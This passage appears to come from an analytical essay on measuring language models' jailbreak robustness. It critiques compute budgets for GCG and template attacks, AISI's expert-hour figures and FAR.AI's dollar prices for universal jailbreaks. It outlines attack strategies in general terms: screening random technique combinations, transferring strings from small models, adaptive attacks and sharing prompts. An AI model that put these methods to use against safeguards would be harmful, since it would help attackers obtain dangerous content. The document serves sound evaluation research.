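Extra safety training also had mixed effects. Training Qwen3 4B to resist harmful requests written in ordinary language raised the computation needed for template attacks only from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. It also raised GCG's success rate from 36 to 67 percent, so the trained version was weaker against odd strings. The computation needed to break that version with templates varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, which an overall figure doesn't show.

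The results on model size need more caution. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the computing that GCG needed rose 20-fold, and Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant. But a model 14 times larger takes 14 times as much computing per step, so most of the increase would have occurred even if the attack had needed the same number of steps on both. The fall in GCG's success rate, from 99 to 73 percent, is better evidence of greater resistance. For templates the computing rose only 2.8-fold, partly because the total includes an 8-billion-parameter judge that uses the same amount of computing whichever model is attacked.

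The absolute figures are doubtful. By the stated formula and text lengths, one call to the judge takes about 32 TFLOPs, but the printed total for breaking half of the requests on the smallest model is 8.2 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs don't measure memory use or delays, that the judge makes errors, and that they ran no attacks adapted to a defence and tested no closed frontier models. Ten steps is also a very short run for GCG, so "never" means only that the attack had not succeeded by then.

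### Hours of expert work

Attackers of commercial chatbots don't know the model's size, and humans still find some of the best attacks. Institutions that test these systems therefore often report how long skilled people needed to find an attack. The testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a range of harmful requests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI (2025) says the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours. He also reports that finding a jailbreak took about 30 minutes for some developers' models and about five hours for others. Jailbreaks for biological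 misuse took five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. Davies attributes this difference to developers' investment in protecting against a subset of misuse requests.

These figures hold the goal and the field of misuse fixed, which makes them more informative than a success rate with no budget. A 40-fold rise for biological misuse does not imply any rise for fraud or harassment. The times also depend on luck. If each came from a single search with a constant chance of success per minute, a measured ratio of 42 would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. Real searches probably vary less than that because experts learn as they go, but only repeated searches by several teams would show how much they vary.

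The testers' access matters too. In an account of its work with AISI, OpenAI says it provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors and the option to switch off some protections during tests. An outsider has none of these and might need longer to find a jailbreak. The defence can also change after the test. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

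Counting the hours testers spend requires some modelling. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's study of filters that screen prompts and replies, divides time into equal blocks and counts a tester as active in any block with at least one query. It uses the block length that best matched the hours testers reported in a survey, and notes that those reports may be too high. Block length affects the total because a tester who sends one message an hour and thinks in between is credited with an hour per message under hourly blocks but only ten minutes under ten-minute blocks.

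The follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes the target more exactly. Testers had to find one strategy that worked for eight harmful requests, and a reply counted if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. Testers reported how long they took to develop their strategies. Because the target is stated, another laboratory could repeat the test, although volunteers' skills and their honesty about time would still differ.

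Customers learn less when a vendor reports only a comparison. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and jailbreak testing inside and outside the company. A customer cannot tell from this whether a skilled attacker would need an hour or a month to jailbreak Astra.

A test can also give attackers more time with a working jailbreak than they would have in practice. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, describes a developer that repairs newly found weaknesses every 24 hours. A real attacker might get only a few useful answers before the repair, while a tester with a prepared list of requests could finish the whole list. The proposed test therefore triggers the repair early, after as many answers as a real attacker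 could use in a day. The measured effort then includes finding a new jailbreak each time the old one stops working.

### A price in dollars

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of universal jailbreaks. Their organisation, FAR.AI, tested commercial models in June and July 2026 in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. An attack counted as universal in a field if it worked on at least 75 percent of 72 harmful requests.

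The price assumes an attacker who tries the random combinations one at a time. The attacker tests each on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and runs the survivors on about 100 requests to confirm them. The expected cost is then roughly

price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried

with an adjustment for near-duplicates, because ten working attacks that vary one idea are harder to hit upon than ten distinct ones.

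| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

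When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the order of the models stayed the same but the prices changed. An attacker who skips the quick test on eight requests would pay about $6,200 instead of $581 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skill also matters. Against Grok 4.5, about three in four combinations assembled by hand were universal in at least one field, compared with about one in 16 random combinations. The prices don't include the expert's time, and Timm and colleagues say they assume an attacker who already has their tools. Their automatic scoring missed 23.6 percent of the successful replies that people identified in a sample, which probably pushes the prices up.

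In the entries marked "over $14,200", no combination was universal. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work, so an attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try at least 333. The $14,200 floor therefore depends on how many combinations the evaluators tested, and 2,000 straight failures would have doubled it for the same model. The formula also multiplies by each model's price per query, but the printed floor is the same for all four models, so it seems to be a shared cap and cannot rank the models that reach it.

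The floor also applies only to attacks in the pool. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies, which they consider especially effective against the most robust models. They found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in their 1,500 combinations, although AISI's team had developed one for cyberattack requests in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, but a team that adapts as it works is also much stronger than a fixed list of attacks.

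### What a price leaves open

If an attack succeeds for $300, breaking the model costs at most $300, and it could cost less if someone knows a cheaper way. The measured effort is therefore only an upper bound on robustness, just as an image classifier's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. A failed search does not give a lower bound, because it covers only the methods the evaluators tried.

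The effort per attacker also falls as people share attacks. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, that works out to about 25 seconds of work per person. Attackers can also search on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them against an 8-billion-parameter one without searching on the larger model. The strings worked on only 15 percent of the requests. Developers can patch a prompt that circulates widely, though Timm and colleagues found that the idea behind a published prompt often still works after some adaptation.

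A defence may also make the attacker's search take more effort without removing the weakness, as the neural perplexity filter did in Boreiko and colleagues' tests. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against twelve published defences, most of which had reported near-zero failure rates.

They still argue that making attacks take more effort can protect users as well as making them fail more often, because real attackers have limited resources and give up when the result isn't worth the effort. Whether this holds depends on whether the defence makes it harder to find a working prompt or harder to get a harmful answer with one. An attacker has to find the prompt only once and can then share it, so a defence that only lengthens the search loses its value when a working prompt leaks. If the model gives a harmful answer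 to one attempt in 200 even with the best known prompt, every user of that prompt still has to make about 200 attempts for each answer, and the developer has about 200 chances to notice. This is a good reason to report the effort of finding a prompt separately from the number of attempts it then takes to get a harmful answer.

Security engineers have long accepted such limits. They rate a cipher by its work factor, the computing an attacker needs to break it, and a safe by how many minutes it withstands a crew with specified tools. These ratings help buyers choose protection that suits what they are protecting, without implying that it is unbreakable. On this view, a model can be robust enough even if some text breaks it, as long as breaking it costs more than its harmful answers are worth to the attackers its developer expects. A price of $14,200 might deter a casual attacker but not a government.

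The comparison is weaker in two respects. Cryptographers know that each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker might have to try, but no one has a comparable rule for adding a filter or another round of safety training. A universal jailbreak also works for anyone who has the text until the developer blocks it, whereas opening one safe does not open others of the same model. Ratings of language models therefore go out of date much faster. Timm and colleagues plan to revise their set of attacks as techniques improve, so a price from July 2026 will be comparable only with prices from the same edition of the test.
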